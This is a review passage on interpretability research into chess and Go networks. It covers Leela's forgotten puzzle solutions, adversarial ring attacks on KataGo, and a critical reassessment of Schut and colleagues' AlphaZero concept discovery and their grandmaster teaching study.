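*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines mistakes on a much larger scale, in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. The team, based at the Fraunhofer research institute HHI, wanted to know which move the network would play if its calculation stopped early. They let the layers run up to a chosen point, set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the policy head. Then they entered the resulting players in a tournament. (They number the layers from 0 to 14.)

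| Move read out after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the normal output) | 2268 |

Strength rises at every layer, but the last three layers supply 1,151 of the 1,917 points. These ratings may understate what the earlier layers have worked out, because the policy head learned to interpret the final activations and may be unable to use much of the information in earlier ones. For example, information about the third move already affects the output in layer 10, where the player read out from the network is rated only 1,082.

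In many puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first, but the network's final output was a different move. The Fraunhofer team collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles using the selection rules of Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

Some of these early solutions must be luck, because there are so many layers to read from. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution was still the top move after the final attention module, so only the last feed-forward module displaced it. The look-ahead experiments also gave similar results on forgotten and solved puzzles. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles and 90% in solved ones. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value head rated the position after the solution above the position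 after the move it chose.

What gets dropped has a pattern. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. The team suspected a learned preference for safe play that suits most positions but overrides the solution in these. To test for one, they calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change a Stockfish concept c, such as king safety:

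expected change in c = Σ p(m) × [c(after move m) − c(before)]

where p(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves. The late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The team then changed the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, raising its success rate from 88.6% to about 92%. Changing the activations in random directions helped much less.

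This is good evidence that a preference for safety affects the output, but weaker evidence that this preference made the solutions disappear. Puzzles reward bold moves, so pushing the network toward them should help even on puzzles that no layer had solved, and the same push did solve 34.4% of those. The final layer's influence also improves play overall, adding about 600 Elo points.

The team also checked whether training had taught the network to avoid these moves. They ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it devoted 93.1% of its visits to the solution, so training would have rewarded the right move if such positions had come up. With enough search, the complete program also finds the solutions, though more slowly than if it used the policy read out one layer earlier. In normal use, then, the effect of forgetting may mainly be that Leela takes longer to solve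 these puzzles.

### A weakness found by training opponents

Search does not correct all of the network's mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The new program could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

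The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The team blocked that trick and trained a new attacker, which placed a small group that looked lost and led KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around it. The attacker then slowly surrounded the ring and captured it. A person who has played for a few months might see the danger, and the ring is easy to save until late. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

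The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any person. With ten million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker plays badly enough that amateurs beat it.

A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Others have used it against several more programs, including ELF OpenGo. Tomlin and colleagues had found no sign of the weakness when they probed ELF OpenGo.

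KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. In the other, they trained a new Go program as a transformer, in case the weakness came from existing programs' use of convolutional networks, which combine information from nearby points. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

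| Defended program | Successful attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with many capturable stones | 512 | 81% |
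| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker in the fifth row, for example, won only 4% of its games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. The defended programs also usually beat the attackers they had trained against. But training on one kind of ring did not protect them against slightly different rings, although people find all of them about equally easy to handle. KataGo seems to have learned particular shapes rather than the general fact that a ring needs room to survive like any other group.

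Wang and colleagues looked inside the network once they knew what to look for. They built pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones completed or broke the ring but hardly affected the game. Within each pair, the activations were similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few of the 256 channels differed clearly. The same channels had changed in a version of KataGo trained on ring positions, so they are probably involved in the mistake.

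### What a partial reading can miss

A probe's score is an average over the positions in its test set, so rare failures barely affect it. Suppose a ring group decides the outcome in one test position out of 10,000. A probe for whether a group is safe could be wrong about all of these positions and lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness.

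Tracing a path has a different limitation, because it starts from a particular position and move. People could recognise the missed mate and the forgotten puzzles as mistakes because they knew the correct answer from the rules or the puzzle collection. In Go, nobody had a collection of ring positions, and the strongest program available for evaluating a position was KataGo or another with the same blind spot.

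Selecting features by their individual effects can also miss a cause that the network spreads over several features. In the missed mate, features in three layers represented the bishop's control of h7, and removing any one of them had little effect. A list of the 200 most influential features could leave out every feature in such a group, even if together they determined the move.

Reading the network might still have exposed the weakness in Go, since none of these studies tried to find it that way before the attack. Someone who tested a probe for a group's safety on many unusual shapes might have noticed that the probe failed on rings. But they would have had to think of rings or generate enough strange positions to include some, whereas an attacker that learns from wins and losses does not need anyone to think of rings first.

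Training opponents to attack a program also finds only some of its mistakes. Tseng and colleagues found the "gift" attack only when they started from an early version of the attacker that had not yet learned to use rings. Attackers that began with the ring strategy kept finding new kinds of ring, so a program that survived all of them could still have lost to a different kind of attack.

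## How can concepts that have no human name be found?

Researchers need labels, such as the Stockfish scores that McGrath and colleagues used for king safety, to fit a linear probe. Nobody can supply labels for a concept that only the machine has, because nobody knows which positions contain it. Researchers have to start from something else, such as patterns in the program's activations or which moves it chooses over others. If they find a direction in the activations this way, they must then show that it represents a useful idea that players don't already have.

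Schut and colleagues made the most complete attempt to find such concepts. They derived concept vectors from AlphaZero's choices, discarded most of them after trying to teach them to a weaker network, and compared the rest with human games. They have fairly good evidence that the remaining concepts can be taught to a network, but much weaker evidence that people lack them.

### Regularities in the activations

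As a first step, McGrath and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation to AlphaZero's activations. The method looks for a small number of patterns that can be added together to approximate the 256 activations that a layer has for any square:

Z ≈ ΩF

Each row of Z holds the activations of one square in one position, each row of F is a pattern, and Ω contains the weights. If a square had only four activations, for example, the values (4, 2, 0, 0) would be the pattern (2, 1, 0, 0) with a weight of 2. Ω and F may not contain negative numbers, so patterns can add up but never cancel each other out. This tends to make them easier to recognise as separate parts.

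A researcher can then draw the weights of one pattern on the board and look for what the highlighted squares have in common. McGrath and colleagues used this to watch the network compute the possible moves over several layers, but they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. An unexplained pattern might be a concept only the machine has, a mixture of familiar concepts, or something of no use in play, and the factorisation cannot show which. Because a person has to recognise what a pattern means, the method is better suited to rediscovering human concepts than to finding new ones.

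Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, also made use of the program's preferences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a short list of active features, much like the transcoders that another team trained on BT4. Poupart trained one on pairs of positions from Leela's search, one from a line that the search preferred and one from a line that it did not. The features came in two groups. Training pushed the common features c to take the same values for both positions, and the differentiating features d never to be active for both, by adding this penalty:

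‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The plus sign marks the preferred line and the minus sign marks the other. The first term sums the differences between the common features, and the second sums the products of the differentiating features. A product is zero unless its feature is active in both positions.

If this had worked well, the differentiating features would have captured what made the preferred lines better. Poupart tested them by training a linear classifier to identify positions from preferred lines. Its picks were right 57.5% of the time using the differentiating features and 54.1% of the time using the common ones. Guessing would be right half the time if both kinds of position were equally frequent. (The paper's text describes the common features as the better ones, but its table shows the reverse.) Poupart also interpreted two features chosen by hand. One seemed to respond to the safety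 of pieces and the other to threats by rooks, both ideas familiar to any club player.

### Stone patterns in a Go network

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, looked for new ideas in the value head of KataGo. They measured how much particular combinations of stones contribute to its evaluation. White's advantage v is the log odds that the network gives to a White win. For two stones, the contribution of the combination is

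I = v(both stones) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

Suppose these four advantages are 1.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0. The stones are then worth 0.9 separately but 1.5 together, so the combination contributes 0.6. For a larger set S, the general formula is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, and v(T) is the advantage when only the stones in T remain. The number of subsets doubles with each stone, so the team analysed ten stones per board, five of each colour, and left all the others in place. That still required 1,024 evaluations for each board. They also allowed for "or" combinations, whose effect is present as long as at least one of the stones is.

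After the team adjusted the method to favour simple combinations, more than 90% of the combinations had only small effects. The team still typically needed between 100 and 250 combinations to explain the evaluation of a single board, too many for anyone to learn from, so they looked for groups of stones that recurred in many combinations. With guidance from professional players, they marked 50 such groups. They then calculated each group's contribution by giving it a share of the effect of every combination that contained it. For example, a group of three stones receives three fifths of the effect of a five-stone combination.

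Many of the results made sense to the professionals. On one board, adding a certain white stone to a group lowered the group's value for White, and the players agreed this stone was a wasted move. Other results confused them, such as a group of three stones that contributed 1.00 in White's favour when a group sharing two of those stones contributed 1.15 in Black's favour.

Zhou and colleagues present the confusing cases as new insights into Go, but they did not test whether a player who learned such a pattern would choose better moves. The cases could instead result from the method, because removing stones produces boards unlike those in real games. The team had to correct for the network's odd behaviour when one colour had many more stones than the other. KataGo may also be wrong in these cases, as it is about ring-shaped groups, where its judgements differ from those of human players because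 of an error rather than an insight.

### Turning AlphaZero's choices into a vector

Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in positions that were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late. To find such positions, they compared the policy heads of two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, across 1,308 of its games. The two versions chose different moves in 3,974 positions.

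Next, they needed an equivalent of labelled examples. They ran AlphaZero's tree search from each position and took the best line of play it found, along with a second line that had a clearly lower value or fewer visits. A concept that explained the choice should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along the rejected one. They ignored pairs in which both lines were about equally good, because the choice might then be arbitrary.

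In one example, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened Black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and begins to move its pieces to the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, though it looks wrong because it takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to reorganise. The positions after the queen's retreat belong to the chosen line, and a rejected line might start with the capture on h5.

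Call the activations after t moves of the chosen line z⁺(t), and those after t moves of the rejected line z⁻(t). Schut and colleagues looked for the vector v that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

The constraints require the vector to score the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step. Minimising the total size of the weights keeps irrelevant information out of the vector, as the sparsity penalty does for a probe. When AlphaZero chooses a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

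They also added rejected lines that branch off later in the chosen line. After AlphaZero's first move in that line, for example, the search considers several replies, and each worse continuation adds constraints. With more constraints, fewer vectors fit by accident, and one vector is less likely to mix several ideas.

A small example shows how the problem is solved. Suppose a layer has only two activations and there are two steps to compare. The chosen line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, −1) at the first step and (2, 0) at the second. Suppose also that the chosen line has to win each comparison by a margin of at least 1. The vector (v₁, v₂) must then satisfy

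2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ ≥ 1

The second condition means that v₁ must be at least 0.5. Of the vectors that meet both conditions, (0.5, 0) has the smallest total weight, so the concept depends only on the first activation. The size of the margin doesn't affect the direction. A margin of 2, for example, would give (1, 0), which points the same way.

Without any margin, the solution would be (0, 0). A vector of zeros gives every position a score of 0, so it satisfies every constraint, and no vector has a smaller total weight. Schut and colleagues print the constraint without a margin in the article, and in the appendix to the preprint they name only a standard solver. They must have excluded the zero vector somehow, because otherwise every position would have counted as an example of every concept, and their later tests could not have distinguished one concept from another. Anyone repeating the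 study would have to guess how they did it, but a positive margin is the usual choice.

Even with a margin, finding a vector is very little evidence of a concept. A chosen line ten moves long gives at most a few dozen comparisons, while the layer the team mainly used has 16,384 activations. With so many more weights than comparisons, some vector will nearly always fit, whether or not AlphaZero had a single reason for its choice. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their vectors represent known concepts or apply only to the position they came from. They tested the method on labelled human themes by amplifying the vectors, but that test can't show whether any particular new vector represents a concept.

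The disagreement between the two versions also doesn't guarantee that the concept was learned late. The team used the disagreement to choose positions, but computed the vector by comparing lines within one search. In the example with the queen's retreat, the weaker version might have preferred a different slow move, while the line rejected in the search began with the capture. The vector could then represent an idea that both versions understood.

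### Teaching a weaker network

If a vector represents a real concept, it should apply to other positions, and a player who studies some of them should do better on the rest. Schut and colleagues tested this first with a network as the student:

1. They ran tree search on many more positions and kept those in which the vector scored the chosen line at least as high as a rejected line at every step. These are the concept's prototype positions.
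2. As the student, they took the latest checkpoint of AlphaZero that agreed with the fully trained network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. They trained the student on a random part of the prototypes, adjusting its policy head to match the teacher's.
4. They measured how often the student and the teacher chose the same move in the remaining prototypes.

In the third step, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of move probabilities,

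KL = Σ π(m) ln(π(m)/s(m))

where π(m) is the teacher's probability for move m and s(m) is the student's. It is zero when the two agree on every move, and large when the student gives a low probability to a move that the teacher favours.

A weak student might improve after studying any of AlphaZero's moves, so the team also trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games in which AlphaZero had a meaningful plan. For the concepts they show, students improved much more on the held-out prototypes after studying prototypes than random positions. A student taken from 16,000 training steps went through a small set of prototypes 50 times. AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach the same level on the concept.

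This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues link this figure to the 20% limit on the student's initial agreement, so the removed concepts seem to include those for which they had no suitable student, as well as any that a student failed to learn.

The success on held-out positions is good evidence that the prototypes of a surviving concept have something in common, but it is less clear that they share one specific idea. Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so at least part of the benefit was general. The prototypes may simply be more instructive, perhaps because the best move in them stands out more clearly. According to the article, prototypes chosen with a random vector would bring no improvement, which is evidence against the possibility that selecting positions with any vector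 would work. One could train a student on the prototypes of one concept and test it on those of another to see how much of the benefit is specific to the concept.

The students were also weak. Kramnik had found that a version at 16,000 training steps still misjudged the value of material. A student at that level could learn much from AlphaZero that every grandmaster already knows, so the filter can show that a concept is learnable but not that it is advanced.

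Using the teacher's moves as the correct answers could also reward mistakes. If AlphaZero had a blind spot like KataGo's, and one of the vectors represented the mistaken judgement, a student could learn to make the same mistake in new positions and still pass the test. AlphaZero's choice is probably right in most positions, especially after a search. But since the definition of a concept requires the knowledge to be useful, it would be better to check the student's moves with a different strong program, or to measure whether the student wins more games from those positions.

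### Comparing the vectors with human games

Some of the remaining concepts might still be familiar to people. To remove those, Schut and colleagues gave each concept's vector a novelty score, based on whether it is easier to build from AlphaZero's games or from human ones.

They passed positions from both kinds of game through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. For each kind they then used singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds a set of perpendicular directions from which all the recorded activations can be built. With the first k directions from each set, they approximated the concept vector as closely as possible and measured the remaining error. The novelty score is

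error with k directions from human games − error with k directions from AlphaZero's games

Suppose the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), the main direction in human games is (1, 0) and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). The best approximation using the human direction alone is (0.6, 0), which misses the vector by 0.8. AlphaZero's direction gives (0, 0.8), which misses it by 0.6. The score is positive, so the vector is closer to what happens in AlphaZero's games. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. They used the same k for both sources because the source with more directions would otherwise have had an advantage.

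This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

A positive score is a weak requirement, because it can be arbitrarily small. The comparison also seems to favour AlphaZero, because Schut and colleagues built the vectors from positions in AlphaZero's games and from lines that AlphaZero found by search. Such vectors should fit the activations from its games slightly better even when they represent ordinary ideas, which might be why nearly three quarters of the concepts passed. A fair control would be to extract vectors in the same way from positions in human games and calculate their scores. If those vectors fit human games better by as much, the score would mostly reflect where a vector came from.

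Human games are also an incomplete record of what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get to use it, because opponents avoid the positions in which it works.

### More directions in AlphaZero's games

Schut and colleagues also give more general evidence that AlphaZero has learned concepts that people have not. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between grandmasters. For several layers of AlphaZero's network, they calculated the rank of the activations produced by each set of positions, which is the number of independent directions needed to construct all the activations in that set. They use this rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

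| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Largest possible rank | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

(They count layers from 0, so layer 19 is the last one in the main body. Layer 23 belongs to the policy head.)

AlphaZero's games have 412 more directions than human games in layer 19 (5%) and 227 more in layer 23 (3%). Schut and colleagues conclude that something other than a wider variety of positions, which AlphaZero might reach partly because its games are longer, must explain the difference in these later layers. They argue that greater variety should also have raised the rank of the input, but that rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero.

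But the rank of the input is a poor measure of variety, because it ignores which features of a position occur together. Suppose we record two facts about each position, such as whether there is a white queen on c1 and a white pawn on h5, using 1 for true and 0 for false. If the human sample contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), while AlphaZero's also contains (1, 1), both samples have an input rank of 2. Now suppose a later layer keeps both numbers and adds a third, which is 1 only when both facts are true.

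| | Activations in the later layer | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| AlphaZero's sample | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

AlphaZero's games have a higher rank in this layer than the human games, although the input ranks are equal. The extra direction represents a combination that anyone can understand but that didn't occur in the human sample. Real networks compute thousands of such combinations, so a gap of 5% could easily arise because the two sets of games contain different kinds of position.

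Both sets of activations also come from AlphaZero's network, so comparing them shows which parts of that network each kind of game activates, not how a grandmaster thinks about the same positions. Games between beginners who play random legal moves would be full of bizarre positions that grandmasters never reach, and the activations from those games might well have a higher rank than those from grandmasters' games. That higher rank would not be evidence that the beginners had superhuman knowledge. DeepMind could easily test this, and the result would show how much a difference in rank has to do with skill.

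The gap might also depend on a small part of the sample. A single unusual position can add a direction, so the 412 extra directions could come from as few as 412 positions, or 2.4% of the total. The team used more positions than the layer has activations to keep the sample size from limiting the rank, but a larger sample of human games might still reveal further directions and narrow the gap. Plotting the rank against the number of positions would help, as would comparing two separate samples of human games to see how much the rank varies by chance.

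*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, however, describes the program's games as less varied than human ones. If that also holds for the games in this sample, the higher rank is harder to explain by variety alone. AlphaZero may also reach unfamiliar positions because it understands something that leads it there, in which case its superhuman knowledge would cause the wider use of its network. The rank comparison is compatible with this explanation but does not favour it over the simpler one, that AlphaZero's games exercise its own network more widely. One could test between the two by matching the samples for stage of the game and pieces on the board, then checking whether the gap in rank remains.

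The comparison was more useful for deciding where to search. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in layers 19 and 23 because activations from AlphaZero's games spanned clearly more directions there than those from human games, and because late layers are more likely to affect the choice of move. If a machine-only concept exists, it is reasonable to look for it in activations that human games rarely produce.

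### Finding words for the result

This process gives the researchers a vector and a set of prototype positions, but no description. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept behind the queen's retreat to c1 as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies. They admit that it may not be clear what another concept's prototypes have in common.

To learn more about what a vector represents, the researchers drew a graph linking the new concepts to human-labelled ones, based on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. One new concept had a positive link leading to White's space and a negative link coming from it. The researchers suggest that the plan is to gain space, which is easier for a player who has little of it. The same concept had positive links with recapturing pieces, perhaps because the plan often wins material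 back later. These readings are plausible, but the method makes them hard to refute. If the negative link had been positive, one could have argued that players with more space can more easily gain even more.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that this difficulty is general. People and machines divide the world into different concepts, so people will need new words for the machines' concepts. In chess, a name might be enough once players have studied the examples. They already use words such as "outpost" for ideas they learn mostly from positions.

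In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) instead try to find descriptions in ordinary language. Their method, BinProp, has a language model compare two continuations and look for properties that appear in only one of them. In a 2019 game between Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand, for example, it explains the difference between the pawn move Anand played and the one Stockfish rates higher. They score an explanation by how well its ideas carry over to new positions. Language models asked directly to explain a move did poorly and often relied on superficial features of the board. BinProp nearly tripled the average score, and it also found useful ideas in Go, draughts and shogi without adjustment.

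Like the method of Schut and colleagues, BinProp compares a better line with a worse one and tests the result on new positions. But it uses only the moves, not a network's activations, so it can produce a good reason for playing a move that may not be the reason the program chose it. Because BinProp describes concepts in existing words, it will probably do best with new combinations of familiar ideas.

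Researchers could combine the two methods. A language model could compare the chosen and rejected lines in some of a concept's prototypes and describe how they differ. Researchers could then test whether that description distinguishes the chosen lines from the rejected ones in the remaining prototypes. If it did so as well as the vector does, the concept could be put into words, and players could judge whether they already knew it.

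## Could grandmasters learn AlphaZero's concepts?

Schut and colleagues tried to teach some of the concepts that had passed both filters to four of the world's best chess players. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then solved a new set. Together they chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterward. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance. But the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts, and the experiment had no control group to distinguish the two.

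In 1988 Donald Michie divided machine learning systems into three classes. A weak system only predicts better as it gets more data, a strong one also provides hypotheses and explanations, and an ultrastrong one can teach a hypothesis to a person. *Learning to Play* classes AlphaGo as weak. The grandmaster study aimed to meet the ultrastrong standard without meeting the strong one, since the players saw example positions but nobody told them what the positions had in common.

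### The three phases

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's analysis published on Lichess. Each has won a world title in open classical, open blitz or women's classical chess. Kramnik had already judged AlphaZero's games as a co-author of McGrath and colleagues' paper, so at least one participant knew its style well. The published scores are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether this helped him.

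The experiment had three phases:

1. The player chose a move in each puzzle of a first set and summarised the reasoning behind it.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, now with AlphaZero's move and the continuations that its search had found.
3. The player solved a second set of new puzzles on the same concepts.

Three of the players worked on three concepts each and the fourth on four, with four puzzles per concept in each set. The total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player seems to count the first set twice, which leaves about 24 to 32 different positions. Nobody knew in advance which concepts people could learn, so the team gave each player different ones, covering 13 in all. They split the puzzles between the two sets at random. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues say they marked a correct move as wrong if the player's reasoning for it was wrong.

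The players never saw labels for the concepts, so a player with three concepts had 12 solutions to study and no indication of which four belonged together. The players also had only four examples per concept and a fixed amount of time to study them, whereas the student networks had gone through their prototypes 50 times.

### The scores

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Gain in puzzles |
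|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

(The preprint gives the fourth player's second score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The counts here come from the 2025 article, although it still prints the smaller gain of 6 percentage points.)

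If the lesson had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 25% and 47% would arise about 3% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Because the team split the puzzles at random, this figure allows for the chance that the second set was easier. But the result depends heavily on the first player, who solved no puzzles before the lesson. The other three together went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

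Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average seven standard errors above zero.

That standard error seems too small. The gains have to add up to 11 puzzles, with eight concepts gaining at least one and two losing at least one. The least spread-out set of numbers that fits is five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three zeros and two losses of 1. Its standard deviation is 1.14, so the standard error is

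1.14 / √13 = 0.32

Any other set that fits would have a larger standard error, so the average gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the printed figure suggests.

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One concept involves moves that improve White's pieces and prepare an unusual sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

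In one of the first-phase puzzles, this grandmaster chose 9.Be3, moving a bishop to e3 on White's ninth move. This is a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead plays 9.Bg5. Black can drive the bishop back to e3 by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. Each side has then spent one extra move, so the position is the same as after 9.Be3 except that Black's pawn is on h6. This difference matters in AlphaZero's main line.

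| Moves | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9.Bg5 h6 | White's bishop comes out and Black's pawn attacks it |
| 10.Be3 O-O | The bishop retreats and Black castles, which moves the king behind the pawns on that side |
| 11.Nxd4 exd4 | The players exchange knights |
| 12.Qxd4 Ng4 | White's queen takes a pawn, and Black's knight moves away so that the bishop behind it attacks the queen |
| 13.hxg4 Bxd4 | White leaves the queen where it is and takes the knight, and Black takes the queen |
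| 14.Bxd4 | White takes the bishop |

White has given up a queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six, plus the pawn taken on move 12. Players usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but here White goes on developing pieces. Schut and colleagues explain that White is better because Black's pawn on h6 leaves the king vulnerable, and that White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7. The capture on move 13 also takes White's pawn off the h-file, so a White rook could attack along that file.

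Comparing the same two positions on Lichess gives the same result. The blogger also gives a less spectacular reason for 9.Bg5. After the immediate 9.Be3, Black can exchange knights, move the other knight to the edge of the board and advance the f-pawn, with a good position. That advance is less effective once the h-pawn has moved, so a player could have good reason to choose 9.Bg5 without seeing the queen sacrifice.

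### A quiet queen move and an edge pawn

Another puzzle on the same concept starts with 21.Qd2, a queen move that captures nothing. In AlphaZero's main line, White advances a pawn to b4 five moves later, although White's king is directly behind it on b1. Black's queen takes the pawn with check, and the king steps into the corner. White then gives up another pawn and a knight, and a rook that had gone to h3 crosses the board to a3. Black's position opens up at a bad moment, and White ends up better.

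The grandmaster missed 21.Qd2 too, but later explained it well. The move stops a Black knight from reaching e4, protects White's pawn on f4 and puts the queen on a better square in case White plays b4. Only the b4 advance seemed "not natural". It breaks two familiar rules by giving away material and exposing White's own king.

The preprint by Schut and colleagues also describes a position in which the grandmaster did not find AlphaZero's move. The move was 18.a4, which advances the pawn at the left edge of White's side. It captures nothing but gains space, which AlphaZero prioritises over material in this position. Players had known since 2019 that AlphaZero tended to advance its edge pawns, but knowing this is evidently not enough to recognise when such an advance is the best move.

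### What the grandmasters thought

The players commented favourably, calling ideas "clever" and "very nice" and describing some moves as "something new". They also found the positions very complicated, and one said that an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

These comments are good evidence that AlphaZero's moves can surprise and interest the best players. They are weaker evidence that the players learned its concepts, because the players were mostly reacting to individual positions. A player who had grasped a concept should be able to tell which puzzles belong together. The team could have tested this by mixing the puzzles from two concepts and asking the players to separate them, both before and after the lesson. An improvement would have shown that the players had learned something specific, even if they couldn't name it.

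### Other reasons why the scores might rise

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. They argue that this effect should be smaller for top players than for weaker ones, because top players routinely search for non-obvious ideas.

That is plausible for a serious game, but less convincing for these puzzles. The team favoured positions in which weaker versions of AlphaZero chose a different move, so the most obvious move is probably wrong unusually often. Someone who had seen 12 solutions, many of them quiet or odd-looking, could do better on the next set just by distrusting the natural move. The rule about reasoning reduces the problem of lucky guesses but doesn't remove this effect, because a player who looks longer at unusual moves will also find correct reasons for some of them. Somebody also had to judge the written reasoning,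 and a judge who knew which answers came after the lesson might have been a little more generous with those.

Players could also have improved through practice or by spending more effort on the second set. A control group that solved both sets without a lesson would measure this. Another group could study positions from AlphaZero's games that were unrelated to the concepts, to separate the effect of learning the concepts from that of seeing AlphaZero's general style. Schut and colleagues made the second comparison for their student networks but not for the people. Since the four players studied different concepts, the team could also have tested each player on another player's concepts after the lesson. An equally large improvement on those concepts would have suggested that the players had learned AlphaZero's general style.

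Another difficulty is that players' answers were marked correct only if they agreed with AlphaZero, whose choice is not always the only good one. In the Ruy Lopez, for example, separate training runs produced versions of AlphaZero that favored different replies for Black, so a player's score there would depend on which version provided the answers. The team excluded comparisons in which AlphaZero's two lines were about equally good, but a player could have chosen a move in neither line.

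Researchers could settle this by using another strong engine to calculate how much each answer worsened the player's position. This would also separate serious mistakes from wrong answers that were nearly as good as AlphaZero's move. Outsiders can't do this for the existing answers because the team has withheld individual responses to protect the players' privacy.

### From the preprint to the article

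Schut and colleagues were more cautious in their 2025 article than in their 2023 preprint. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that they had shown that top human experts can learn the concepts. In the article's abstract, they describe a small-scale "preliminary human study" and call the result a proof of concept. They also acknowledge in the article that the players may have been primed to look for counterintuitive moves, and that statistical conclusions would require a larger study. Yet elsewhere in the article, they say that the average gain per concept is statistically significant.

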